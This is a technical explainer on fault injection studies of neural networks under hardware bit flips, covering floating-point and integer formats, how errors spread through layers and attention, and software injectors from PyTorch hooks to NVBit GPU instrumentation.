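# Fault injection studies of neural network resilience to bit flips

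## Bit flips, number formats and the parts of a fault injection experiment

Fault injection tests a computer system by deliberately introducing errors. The experimenter corrupts one part of a computation, lets the rest run, and compares the result with that of an uncorrupted run. In studies of neural networks, the error is usually a *bit flip*, in which a stored or computed binary digit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Such errors also happen on their own. They are rare on any one chip, but the largest AI models train on tens of thousands of chips for months. Google estimated that a hidden hardware error occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models (cited in *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026).

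Most experimenters inject faults in software: a program changes a number in the network and continues running. This takes few resources and works on almost any machine. But real faults start in transistors and wires, and can corrupt many numbers at once or recur for months. It is therefore unclear how well software experiments predict the effects of real faults, and finding out requires other kinds of evidence.

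### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a sequence of arithmetic operations on arrays of numbers, organised in *layers*. Each layer has a table of numbers, called *weights*, learned during training. The layer multiplies its inputs by these weights, sums the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results, called *activations*, to the next layer. An image classifier takes pixel values as input and outputs a score for each possible label, while a language model outputs a score for each possible next piece of text.

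Nearly all of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. Lemieux and Overton (2026), in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, write the dominant step as C ← AW + B, where A holds activations, W holds weights and B holds added constants called biases. To get one entry of C, the chip multiplies the entries of a row of A by those of a column of W and adds up the products, often thousands of them. A wrong entry in W can therefore corrupt a whole column of C, and a wrong entry in A can corrupt a whole row. An error in computing a single sum corrupts only one entry until the next layer mixes it with the others.

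*Inference* is running a finished network on new inputs. During *training*, a program also measures how wrong the outputs are (the *loss*) and works backwards through the layers to find the *gradients*, which describe how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process many thousands of times. The program also uses matrix multiplications to compute the gradients, so an error in one of those multiplications can end up in the weights.

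### How bits encode a number

Most networks use *floating-point* numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits gives the exponent, and the remaining bits give the *mantissa*, the digits after the binary point. An ordinary number has the value

(−1)^s × 1.m × 2^(e − bias)

where s is the sign bit, m the mantissa and e the stored exponent. The leading 1 is the same for every ordinary number, so the formats do not spend a bit on it. The bias is a constant that lets the stored exponent stay positive even when the true exponent is negative. The three common formats divide their bits differently, as Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, set out for FP32 and FP16 and Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, for BF16. Counting starts at 0 from the least significant bit.

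| Format | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Bias | Largest magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | bit 31 | bits 30–23 (8 bits) | bits 22–0 (23 bits) | 127 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | bit 15 | bits 14–10 (5 bits) | bits 9–0 (10 bits) | 15 | about 65,500 |
| BF16 | bit 15 | bits 14–7 (8 bits) | bits 6–0 (7 bits) | 127 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |

The number 0.5 is 1.0 × 2^−1. In BF16 its stored exponent is −1 + 127 = 126, or 01111110 in binary, and its mantissa is all zeros, giving the pattern 0 01111110 0000000. The first bit of the exponent field is the *top exponent bit*, which is bit 14 in the 16-bit formats and bit 30 in FP32. It is 0 for every number with a magnitude below 2. Flipping it can change a value by an enormous factor, whereas flipping a mantissa bit changes the value by at most half.

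BF16 has the same sign and exponent fields as FP32 but fewer mantissa bits, which makes conversion between the two easy. FP16 has more mantissa bits and fewer exponent bits than BF16, giving it finer precision over a much smaller range. Newer 8-bit floating-point formats (FP8) have only four or five exponent bits.

Two exponent patterns have special meanings. An exponent of all zeros represents zero or a very small number. An exponent of all ones represents infinity or, if any mantissa bit is 1, *NaN* ("not a number"), the result of an invalid operation such as 0/0. The floating-point standard requires arithmetic on a NaN to give another NaN, so that invalid results do not go unnoticed. As a result, one NaN can spread through an entire network.

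INT8 has no exponent and stores each value as a whole-number code from −128 to 127. The program keeps a separate *scale factor* S, and sometimes a *zero point* Z, to convert between these codes and real values. Breier and colleagues give the rule as q = round(r/S) + Z, where r is the real value and q its code. With S = 0.01 and Z = 0, a weight of 0.37 becomes the code 37, or 00100101. Flipping any bit produces another of the same 256 codes, which limits the error in a stored weight.

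That limit does not apply to every number in an INT8 network. Many weights share one scale factor, often a floating-point number, and a flip in that factor changes all of them. Chips also add up INT8 products in 32-bit integers, where flipping a high bit can change the sum by far more than any INT8 value.

### Why bits go wrong

The classic cause of a bit flip is a particle strike. Neutrons from cosmic rays, or alpha particles from a chip's own packaging, release electric charge in the silicon, and if enough of it collects at a transistor, the stored bit flips. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these events, which leave the hardware unharmed, from lasting flaws: manufacturing defects, design bugs and wear. Some defective chips pass the factory's tests and begin to make errors only after weeks or months in service.

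Many lasting flaws cause errors by delaying signals. Between two ticks of a chip's clock, a signal has to pass through a chain of circuits and settle before the next storage element records it, so designers allow some extra time. A slightly defective or worn transistor uses up part of this margin, and heat or a faster clock can use up more. If the signal arrives late, the chip records the wrong bit. Lowering the supply voltage saves energy, but it also reduces the margin by slowing the transistors and makes memory cells less able to hold their state.

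Chip defects now seem to matter more than particle strikes in data centres. Meta (2025) puts bit flips of the kind caused by particle strikes at about one fault per million devices, and *silent data corruption* (wrong results without any error signal) at about one per thousand. Vavelidou and colleagues give the same rate of one in a thousand for chips with defects that corrupt data. Meta gives no time period for its figures, so the thousandfold gap is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

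Engineers sort faults by how long they last. A *transient* fault occurs once. A *permanent* fault is always present, and the standard model is the *stuck-at fault*, a circuit node held at 0 or 1 regardless of its input. An *intermittent* fault recurs under some conditions, such as a certain temperature, voltage or pattern of data. Some authors use these terms differently. Meta calls load-dependent faults "transient", where most other authors would say intermittent, and Vavelidou and colleagues count flaws that depend on timing as permanent, since the flaw never goes away.

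The last two classes are also hard to separate in practice, because a node stuck at 0 does no harm while the correct value there is 0. Tyagi and colleagues therefore treat both classes as one fault with an adjustable probability of showing up at each training step. The probability is 1 for a defect that corrupts every step and far lower for one that seldom acts. Real defects vary widely in how often they cause errors. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from ByteDance's clusters. When they replayed the workload that had exposed each fault, some devices failed every time and others about once in a hundred million replays.

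### Memory faults, computation faults and what ECC covers

Faults also differ in where the wrong bit sits. A *memory fault* corrupts a stored value, usually a weight. The strike that caused it may last only an instant, but the network uses the wrong weight for every input until something rewrites it. A *computation fault* corrupts the result of one operation, and the network discards that result after using it. Experimenters usually imitate this kind of fault by flipping a bit in an activation. A permanent fault in an arithmetic circuit can leave every stored weight unchanged.

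Hardware protects the two places unequally. Memory often has an *error-correcting code* (ECC), extra bits that the memory system computes from the data and checks when it reads the data back. The usual code corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two. NVIDIA lists single-bit correction as a memory feature of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) identifies three gaps in error protection: errors that arise during computation, errors on unprotected communication paths, and groups of three or more flips in memory. Ko and colleagues report that GPU memory has 2 bytes of check data for each 32-byte block, while some failures corrupt up to 4 bytes of the block. They cite a 54-day training run of Meta's Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs in which detected but uncorrectable memory errors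 interrupted the job 72 times, or once every 18 hours on average.

Computation faults are harder to notice. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes one in an INT8 multiplication. A particle flips a bit of the running sum inside the arithmetic circuit, where no error-correcting code checks it, and the chip writes the wrong sum to memory. ECC then protects that sum as if it were correct. On ByteDance's defective GPUs, Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between the number of ECC errors and the silent corruptions.

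Software studies very often flip a single bit in a stored weight, an error that ECC corrects on a data-centre GPU. The results apply directly to devices without such protection. On protected devices, the flipped weight stands in for some other fault, and researchers need to check how similar the two are.

### One experiment from start to finish

Altenbernd and colleagues wanted to know which bits matter when a GPU makes occasional errors while training a language model. Their experiment has all the usual parts of a fault injection study.

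One experiment began with a *fault model*, the assumption about which bits go wrong, where, when and how many at once. It assumed an intermittent computation fault in the matrix-multiply instructions of one GPU. In one of every ten training steps, chosen at random, the fault flipped one bit in the input of one in five of these instructions, also chosen at random.

The team then did a *fault-free run*. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so they fixed the random seed and the order of the data. Two runs without a fault would then end with identical weights, so any difference, however small, must come from the injection. To judge whether an effect was larger than the ordinary variation between seeds, they also trained a model of 60 million weights from ten different seeds for 1,000 steps each, which gave a loss of 4.30 ± 0.006.

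The experiment injected faults with NVBit, an NVIDIA tool that inserts extra code around a GPU program's instructions. The code flipped the selected bit in the input register, a small storage slot inside the processor, just before a chosen multiplication and restored the register just after. Only that calculation went wrong, as in a computation fault, and no stored value stayed corrupted.

Then they trained for 1,000 steps and compared the loss with the baseline. They repeated the experiment for each of the 32 bits of a register that holds two BF16 numbers. Such a set of runs under one fault model is called a *campaign*. Flips in bits 10 and 11 raised the loss by more than the spread between seeds, and flips in bits 12 to 14 produced NaNs. The second number in the register behaved almost identically. Sign and mantissa flips made no noticeable difference to the loss.

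A fault injection campaign can test every flip when there are only 32 bit positions, but most campaigns have too many possible flips to test them all. A network with a billion BF16 weights has 16 billion weight bits, and the timing of each flip adds more cases. Experimenters therefore test a random sample and use it to estimate the results for the rest. They sort the runs by outcome, mainly into *masked* faults that leave the judged output unchanged, silent corruptions that change it without warning, and failures that produce a crash or an error report.

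Fault injection results depend on the fault model. *TreeFI* (2026), which proposes a more efficient sampling method, uses the model common in this literature, in which one fault occurs at a time and flips a single bit. Altenbernd and colleagues also flipped one bit at a time, and they describe their error rates as a stress test, above those reported for large training systems. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and found that fewer than 40% of the resulting bit-flip corruptions involved only one bit.

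### The kinds of evidence

More realistic fault simulations take more computing time. *MRFI* (2023), which introduces an injection tool, reports that simulating faults at the hardware level often takes tens to thousands of times the normal running time, while a well-built injector inside the network software adds almost none. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked between these two levels by flipping bits in GPU instructions, and needed about 300 GPU hours for six language models. Tung and colleagues used more than three million simulator hours for 63 small test programs on a GPU model reduced to two of its processing blocks.

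Physical experiments need no simulator but give experimenters less control over the faults. In particle beam tests, the apparatus also causes errors of its own, and *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* includes advice on filtering these out. Defective machines from data centres provide the most authentic faults, and *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on such machines with training on healthy ones. But experimenters can't choose the faults in these machines, and monitoring them closely can change how often errors occur. Error rates fell when Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring code to two defective GPUs.

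| Kind of evidence | What the experimenter controls | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic analysis | Number format, bit position, starting value | Almost nothing | Whether later layers absorb the error; how often hardware produces it |
| Software injection | Which number or instruction, which bit, which moment | From almost no added time to hundreds of GPU hours | Faults in circuits that software cannot reach; multi-bit patterns, unless the fault model supplies them |
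| Simulated circuits | The exact circuit node and type of fault | Tens to thousands of times normal running time | Large networks run from end to end; the physics of heat and wear |
| Irradiated chips | Type and dose of particles, but not the bit they hit | Beam time and real chips | Where in the chip an error began; defects and ageing |
| Low-voltage hardware | Supply voltage, and through it the rough error rate | Adjustable hardware and separate measurements for each chip | Faults unrelated to voltage; chips with other weak spots |
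| Faulty production machines | The program and its data, but not the fault | A large fleet, plus healthy machines for comparison | Defects that no test has caught; often the exact origin of the error |
| Simulated driving | The fault, the road and the traffic | A whole simulated drive for each injection | Real roads; any fault outside the chosen fault model |

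## What the arithmetic predicts about a flipped bit

A number's format and starting value determine how flipping a given bit changes it. The same arithmetic explains why injection experiments repeatedly find that one bit position out of 16 or 32 causes most of the serious damage.

### The change from each kind of flip

Let x be the value before the flip and x′ the value after it. Ko and colleagues derive the change from x to x′ for BF16, and the same steps work for FP16 and FP32.

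Flipping the sign bit gives x′ = −x, an error of 2|x|. The first mantissa bit adds 1/2 to the leading 1, so flipping it changes the value by at most half. The second adds 1/4, and the limit halves with each later bit. Even flipping all the mantissa bits together changes the value by less than |x|.

Exponent bits behave differently. Counting from k = 0 at the low end of the exponent field, bit k adds 2^k to the stored exponent when it is 1. A flip moves the exponent up or down by that amount, so that

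x′ = x × 2^(2^k) when the bit goes from 0 to 1

x′ = x ÷ 2^(2^k) when the bit goes from 1 to 0

For the eight exponent bits of BF16 and FP32, the factors are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 × 10^9, about 1.8 × 10^19 and about 3.4 × 10^38. Each is the square of the one before.

The size of the error depends on the flip's direction as well as its position. In the exponent, a 0-to-1 flip can produce an error larger than |x|, where x is the original value, but a 1-to-0 flip cannot, because it moves the value towards zero.

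The top exponent bit is 0 for every magnitude below 2, so a flip there changes it to 1, which is the harmful direction. The limit is 2 because BF16 stores the exponent of magnitudes from 1 up to but not including 2 as 127, or 01111111, the largest pattern that begins with 0. Nearly all weights in trained networks are below this limit. In *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) found that more than 99.9% of the parameters were below it in a network that labels the pixels of road scenes.

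No other single flip can lift such a value to 2 or beyond, because the stored exponent stays at 127 or less. For example, 0.001 has the stored exponent 01110101. Apart from the top bit, its most damaging flip is in bit 3, which multiplies it by 256 and gives 0.256, a large relative error but a small absolute one. *Exploiting Data Representation for Fault Tolerance* (Elliott, Hoemmen and Mueller, 2013) used this property in 64-bit scientific computing. It studied dot products, the multiply-and-add sums that make up a matrix multiplication, and found that with normalised data a flip causes an error that is either below 1 or very large. A program can catch the very large errors with a simple range check.

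More than half of single-bit flips in a random 64-bit floating-point number change it by less than one part in a million, according to *Relative error due to a single bit-flip in floating-point arithmetic* (2013). That figure does not apply to neural network formats. BF16 has seven mantissa bits, compared with 52 in the 64-bit format, so flipping even the last mantissa bit of a BF16 number changes it by 0.4% to 0.8%.

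Rounding in a long sum can hide the error from a flipped mantissa bit. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) tested this on BF16 matrix products with 4,096 terms in each sum, using a check that compares sums of the inputs with sums of the outputs. The check caught most exponent flips, slightly fewer sign flips and few high mantissa flips. It never caught a low mantissa flip, because the change was smaller than ordinary rounding error.

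### The value 0.5 in four formats

The table starts from the same value in each number format and shows what it becomes after a flip in the top exponent bit or, for INT8, the top bit of the code. The INT8 scale factor is 0.01 and the zero point is 0.

| Format | Bits for 0.5 | Bits after the flip | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
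| FP32 | as BF16, with 16 more zeros | as BF16, with 16 more zeros | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |
| INT8 | 00110010 (code 50) | 10110010 (code −78) | −0.78 |

FP16 has only five exponent bits, so flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, compared with 2^128 in FP32. In INT8 the top bit is worth −128, so flipping it always moves the weight by 128 steps, or 1.28 if each step is 0.01. More generally, a flip moves a b-bit integer weight by a whole number of steps, at most 2^(b−1) (Yayla and Kumar, 2026, *MCEL*). Breier and colleagues saw the same contrast between floating-point and integer weights in hardware. After an electromagnetic pulse, the range of the stored weights grew about 10^39-fold in FP32 and about a millionfold in FP16, while the integer weights stayed within their limits.

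Two groups of values break the multiplication rule. The first is the values from 1 up to 2. Their stored exponent in BF16 is 01111111, and flipping the top bit makes it all ones, the pattern reserved for infinity and NaN. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024) point out in *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* that in FP32, exactly 1 becomes infinity and everything between 1 and 2 becomes NaN. The same happens in BF16 and FP16. In the paper's networks, the scale factors of *batch normalisation* (a step that rescales activations) were the most sensitive parameters because they usually lie near 1.

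The other exception is zero, whose bits are all 0. Flipping its top exponent bit gives a stored exponent of 128 in BF16 or 16 in FP16, both of which represent the value 2. This makes some activations less vulnerable than weights, since many networks set a large share of their activations to exactly zero.

If every bit is equally likely to flip, one flip in 16 hits the top exponent bit in BF16 and FP16, against one in 32 in FP32. These shares help to explain why Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that language models recovered best from flips in quantised integers, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. They attribute the weakness of BF16 to its large exponent field. That explains why BF16 did worse than FP16, but not why it did worse than FP32, which has an exponent field of the same size. The difference between BF16 and FP32 is consistent with the exponent's share of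 the bits, which is half in BF16 and a quarter in FP32.

### The expected error of a neuron

A network has many weights, and at a given bit error rate several may be wrong at once. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculate the average effect on one *neuron*, which computes the sum y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ from inputs x and weights w. Each stored bit of each weight flips independently with probability p, and the inputs are correct. For integer weights of B bits, the expected squared error is

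E[(y′ − y)²] = p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × Σxᵢ² + p² × (Σxᵢ(1 + 2wᵢ))²

The first term is the variance. A flip in bit k moves the weight by 2^k, so bit k contributes p(1 − p) × 4^k, and the sum of 4^k over all B bits is (4^B − 1)/3. The second term arises because the flips also shift the average weight, and it is tiny when p is small.

A scale factor S multiplies the whole expression by S². For a neuron with INT8 weights and 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, with S = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the expected squared error is about 0.0022. The root-mean-square error is therefore about 0.05.

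For floating-point weights the result has the same two parts:

E[(y′ − y)²] = Σxᵢ²(Ωᵢ − Γᵢ²) + (Σxᵢ(Γᵢ − wᵢ))²

Here Γᵢ is the average of the corrupted weight and Ωᵢ is the average of its square. Flips in the exponent contribute most of Ωᵢ. For a BF16 weight of 0.5, the top exponent bit alone adds p × (2^127)², or about p × 2.9 × 10^76. If all 1,000 weights are 0.5 and p is again one in a million, the root-mean-square error is about 5 × 10^36.

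Expected squared error is a poor guide to what usually happens. The chance that any of the 1,000 top exponent bits flips is only about 0.1%, so in about 999 cases out of 1,000 the neuron avoids the errors that account for nearly the entire average. Ranking formats by expected squared error therefore compares their largest errors rather than their probability of failure.

The calculation also excludes NaN and infinity, because including them would leave no finite average. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight between 1 and 2 produces one of these values, so it contributes nothing to the floating-point figure, although it is among the most destructive flips possible. The calculation also assumes that flips are independent. Bacellar and colleagues note that stuck cells and bursts of errors would add terms, and describe their model as a first approximation to random corruption.

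They conclude that lower precision makes a network more resilient, but for integers this depends on the scale, S. Engineers choose S so that the codes cover the range of the weights. If that range runs from −R to R, then S is 2R/2^B, and S² × (4^B − 1)/3 is about 4R²/3 for any number of bits. With fewer bits, there are fewer to flip, but each step between codes is larger. Yayla and Kumar likewise warn that using fewer bits may not improve error tolerance.

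The shared scale factor is the weak point of integer formats, but random flips seldom hit it. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights, one 32-bit scale factor and one 8-bit zero point, about one random flip in 200,000 hits the scale factor or the zero point.

### How one wrong number spreads

Suppose a layer multiplies activations A by weights W, where

A has the rows (1, 2) and (0.5, 1)

W has the rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4)

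In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit of the first weight changes it from 0.5 to 32,768, which in turn changes the product C = AW.

| | Fault-free | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 of C | 0.7, 1.0 | about 32,768, 1.0 |
| Row 2 of C | 0.35, 0.5 | about 16,384, 0.5 |

The first column is wrong in both rows, so the next multiplication can corrupt every number in its result.

Now suppose the weights are correct and the flip hits the first activation in C, changing 0.7 to about 45,875. The next layer uses that number only to compute the first row of its output. With first-row weights of 1 and 0.5, that row becomes about 45,875 and 22,938, and the second row stays correct.

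In a language model, each row belongs to one *token*, a word or piece of a word. A wrong weight therefore affects every token in the text, while a wrong activation at first affects only one. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced both patterns in a real model in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*. A bit flip in a weight corrupted one column and then the entire output of the next layer. A bit flip in an activation corrupted one row, and the following normalisation step masked the error.

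Tokens in a language model exchange information through *attention*. It compares a *query* from each token with a *key* from every token, turns the resulting scores into shares, and uses them to blend a third set of numbers, the *values*. *ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) put infinities, NaNs and near-infinite numbers into the attention matrices of four language models. A bad entry among the queries spoiled one row of the result, but a bad entry among the keys put a wrong score in every row and eventually spoiled the whole matrix.

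### Operations that dampen or amplify the error

Between multiplications, networks apply functions that differ in how much of a large error they pass on. The *rectifier*, or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a flip turns 0.7 into 45,875, the rectifier passes on the full error. If the flip makes the number negative, the output is 0 and the error is only 0.7. A *sigmoid* function maps every input to a value between 0 and 1, so no finite input can cause an output error larger than 1.

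Bounded functions such as the sigmoid do not repair a NaN. In a 2025 study by Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, flips in the top exponent bit changed 35% of pixel labels on average in a rectifier network. Only 8% of that network's parameters lay between 1 and 2, the range where such a flip produces a NaN. In the sigmoid network, the flips changed 18% of labels on average, and 14% of parameters lay in that range. The sigmoid had contained most of the huge finite errors, so almost all the remaining label changes came from NaNs.

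Language models also normalise each token's row of activations, often by dividing it by its root mean square. Suppose one entry in a row of 4,096 has become 32,768 and the rest are around 0.5. The root mean square is then about 512. Dividing by it reduces the outlier to a manageable 64, but it also reduces the other entries to about 0.001, which almost erases the rest of the token's information.

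Sun and colleagues credit normalisation with containing errors, whereas Ko and colleagues argue that normalisation and *residual connections* help to preserve them. Residual connections add a block's input to its output, so they carry an outlier past the block. Both accounts may be right, since the error shrinks while the affected token stays damaged. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, gives less protection because during inference it uses averages stored from training and so does not adjust to an outlier.

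*Softmax*, the function that turns attention scores into shares, reduces small errors. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) bounds its derivative by 1/2, so a small change in the scores changes the shares by at most half as much. A huge finite score cannot push any share above 1, but it can give one token the entire share and the others none. An infinite score can turn every share in the row into NaN, because programs usually subtract the row's largest score before taking exponentials, and infinity minus infinity is NaN, which then enters the sum that divides every share. A finite error in that sum also corrupts the whole row because, as *FT-Transformer* (2025) explains, it scales every entry by a wrong factor.

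These effects compound over many layers. Bacellar and colleagues model this by assuming that each layer multiplies the error it receives by a constant gain λ. With λ = 0.9, an error shrinks to 4% of its size after 30 layers; with λ = 1.1, it grows 17-fold. Real layers have no constant gain, since a sigmoid or a normalisation step scales an error of 0.01 quite differently from one of 10^38. But the model fits Huang and colleagues' observation that activation errors in the early and middle blocks of language models tended to fade, while errors in the last three or four blocks had too few layers left to correct them.

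### From a wrong number to a wrong decision

A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so an error matters only if it changes which score is highest. Yayla and Kumar call the gap between the two highest scores the *margin*. If the top scores are 7.2 and 6.9, the margin is 0.3. An error that adds 5 to both leaves the decision unchanged, but one that adds 0.4 to only the second score reverses it. The margin varies between inputs, so the same flipped weight can change the label of one image and not another. The flip formulas don't include margins, so researchers have to run the network on real inputs to find out how often decisions change.

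The formulas also don't show how often real faults affect each bit. A faulty arithmetic circuit may flip some bits more often than others, so treating all positions as equally likely is a convenient assumption. Memory faults can also corrupt neighbouring bits together, and the 4-byte failures that Ko and colleagues report could cover two BF16 weights. If such a fault replaced a weight with 16 random bits, the top exponent bit would be 1 half the time, whereas a single random flip in a weight below 2 sets that bit one time in 16.

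## Software that injects faults, from network layers to GPU instructions

Software can flip a bit in a running network at four levels: in the arrays that pass between layers, in the graph of operations that defines the network, in the code a compiler generates, or in the instructions a GPU executes. Faults injected at the lower levels can target more of the operations the machine actually performs, but these experiments usually take longer.

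### Flipping a bit in a stored weight

The simplest experiment corrupts one weight. Most of the tools below work with PyTorch, a software library that stores a network's weights and activations in arrays called *tensors*. This pseudocode flips the top exponent bit of one BF16 weight, runs the network and restores the weight's original value.

```
codes = weight.view(int16)         # same bytes, read as integers
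old = copy(codes[i, j])
codes[i, j] = old XOR (1 << 14)    # flip bit 14
try:
    output = model(input)
finally:
    codes[i, j] = old              # restore, even after an error
```

The first line reads the weight's bytes as an integer without converting its value, so a weight of 0.5 appears as 16,128. An ordinary conversion to an integer would have turned 0.5 into 0 and lost the bit pattern. The XOR operation then flips bit 14, which gives 32,512. As a floating-point weight, those bytes represent about 1.7 × 10^38.

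The copy in the second line is necessary because `codes[i, j]` in PyTorch refers to a place in memory. Without the copy, the last line would write the corrupted value over itself.

### Hooks between layers

An activation does not exist until the network runs, so the program has to change it during the run. PyTorch allows this through *hooks*, functions that it calls before or after a given layer. A hook called after a layer receives the output tensor and can flip a bit in it before the next layer starts.

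Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues used hooks in *PyTorchFI* because inserting an extra layer after every convolution would have forced users to rebuild their networks, and changing PyTorch's source code might have required separate versions for CPUs and GPUs. Their tool first runs a dummy input to record the number and size of the layers, so it can reject locations that do not exist. The user then chooses a location and a type of error, such as a zero, a random value or a single bit flip. During the real run, a hook on each convolution looks up the chosen locations and overwrites the values there. The tool can change weights before the run starts, so they do not need a hook.

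Across 19 image networks, an injection changed the time per inference by less than 10 milliseconds. Most inferences took under 0.2 seconds, so the overhead could still be 5% or more. A more precise measurement is available for the hook-based tool *MRFI*, where single-fault injection increased the time of a GPU test by 1.3%, from 86.83 to 87.94 seconds.

*Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) presents PyTorchALFI, a tool for large campaigns built from a copy of PyTorchFI. It generates every fault in advance and saves the list to a file. For two passes over 5,000 images with up to three faults per image, it prepares 5,000 × 2 × 3 = 30,000 faults. An experimenter can replay the same list on a network with added protection, so differences in outcome cannot come from different fault locations. The tool also records each value before and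 after its flip.

Language models require more control over timing because they run once for every token they generate. LLMFI, Huang and colleagues' tool, corrupts weights with a hook before the layer and activations with a hook after it. The user can time the fault to occur while the model reads the prompt, generates the first token or generates a later one. A model normally reads the prompt and produces the first token in a single pass, so LLMFI adds another pass to separate them. The extra pass and the timing checks inside the hooks increase the running time by 10 to 15%. On one set of multiple-choice questions, a prompt took 870 to 920 milliseconds with the tool and 780 to 840 without it.

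### Rewritten graphs and compiler code

TensorFlow 1, an older Google library, lays out all of a network's operations in a *computation graph* before running any of them, so a tool can rewrite the graph first. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (Beyer, Morozov and colleagues, 2020) describes InjectTF, which copies the graph one operation at a time. In the copy, it wraps each operation of a type the user has listed, such as addition, in code that corrupts one output value with a chosen probability. The original graph stays intact for fault-free runs. TensorFI also duplicates the graph, while its successor TensorFI2 avoids that overhead and can corrupt weights, according to *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024).

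Injecting faults into single operations can show which part of a layer is fragile. In a traffic-sign network, Beyer and colleagues separately tested the additions, subtractions and multiplications that made up one activation function. But every addition in the network had its own chance of a fault, so one run could contain several. The team says this is why accuracy fell further than in their layer-by-layer experiments, which injected at most one flip per run.

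For those experiments they wrote InjectTF2, which works with TensorFlow 2. It runs the data set through the network once, up to the target layer, and stores that layer's outputs. For each new fault, it then reruns only the later layers. This saves time but can take 100 GB of memory. The 2020 version handles only networks whose layers form a single chain, which rules out residual connections.

The third level is the compiler, which translates a program into a simplified instruction language, the *intermediate representation*, before producing code for a particular chip. *(WiP) LLTFI* (Chan, Agarwal and Pattabiraman, 2021) presents a tool that injects faults into the intermediate representation of LLVM, a widely used compiler system. The tool accepts C and C++ programs as well as TensorFlow and PyTorch applications. At this level a matrix multiplication is a loop of loads, multiplications,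 additions and address calculations. Such injectors typically add a function call after a chosen instruction to flip a bit in its result when the program runs.

The compiler has not assigned values to the chip's registers at this stage, so the injector cannot target a particular register. It also cannot inject faults into libraries that are distributed as compiled machine code, and fast GPU matrix multiplications usually come from such libraries.

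### Instrumented GPU instructions

NVBit works on compiled GPU code, so it has neither limitation. A GPU runs a network as a series of small programs called *kernels*. When a kernel's code first loads, NVBit can inspect the instructions and insert a function call before or after any of them. NVIDIA warns that every inserted call slows the program, because the GPU has to save the program's state before the call and restore it afterwards. Tsai, Hari and colleagues (2021) reduced this slowdown with *NVBitFI*, an injector that modifies only the kernels it targets.

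Chai and colleagues used NVBitFI on language models. Their program first records which kernels and instructions the model executes, then lists faults, each defined by an instruction and a register bit. In each trial it runs the model again, flips the listed bits as the instructions execute, and logs either the output or the crash. The team ran 24,000 trials for each of six models in about 800 hours in total, or roughly 20 seconds per trial. Testing on full data sets would have taken far too long, since a single passage from a summarisation data set required trillions of instructions.

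Existing tools based on NVBit mainly cover faults that occur once or are always present. Altenbernd and colleagues needed faults that recurred during training, so they wrote their own injector on top of NVBit. It can target one of the GPU's processing blocks, one parallel lane within it, one kernel and one register, and the training program can switch it on and off. They decided against injecting faults at the layer level because those faults do not spread realistically through the computation, and they ruled out circuit simulators because they are too slow for training.

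### What each level can reach

| Level | Tools | Smallest target | Out of reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | PyTorchFI, PyTorchALFI, MRFI, LLMFI | One weight or finished activation | Partial sums, addresses, control logic, the inside of fused kernels | Under 10 ms per inference (PyTorchFI), 1.3% (MRFI), 10–15% (LLMFI) |
| Graph operations | TensorFI, InjectTF | One value in an operation's output | Addresses, control logic, the inside of each operation | A second copy of the graph |
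| Compiler code | LLTFI | The result of one intermediate instruction | Register assignment, precompiled libraries | Compiling the program again |
| GPU instructions | NVBitFI and other NVBit tools | One bit of a register | Circuits that no instruction can name, such as schedulers | About 20 seconds per trial on small language models |

Faults in memory addresses are the clearest example of what layer tools miss. Chai and colleagues traced one silent corruption to a flip in a register that held an address, which made the GPU store a correct value in the wrong place. Of the 200 silent corruptions they analysed, 22 came from wrong addresses, and illegal memory accesses caused more than 90% of the detected failures. A layer tool changes only the numbers in a tensor, so it gives almost no information about how often a hardware fault would crash the program.

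*Fused kernels* carry out several operations without writing the intermediate results to memory. FlashAttention, for example, computes and uses attention scores inside one kernel, so a hook has no tensor of scores to alter. An experimenter can switch to separate, slower operations, but then the GPU runs different code than it does in normal use. An NVBit tool can instead corrupt a register in the middle of the fused kernel.

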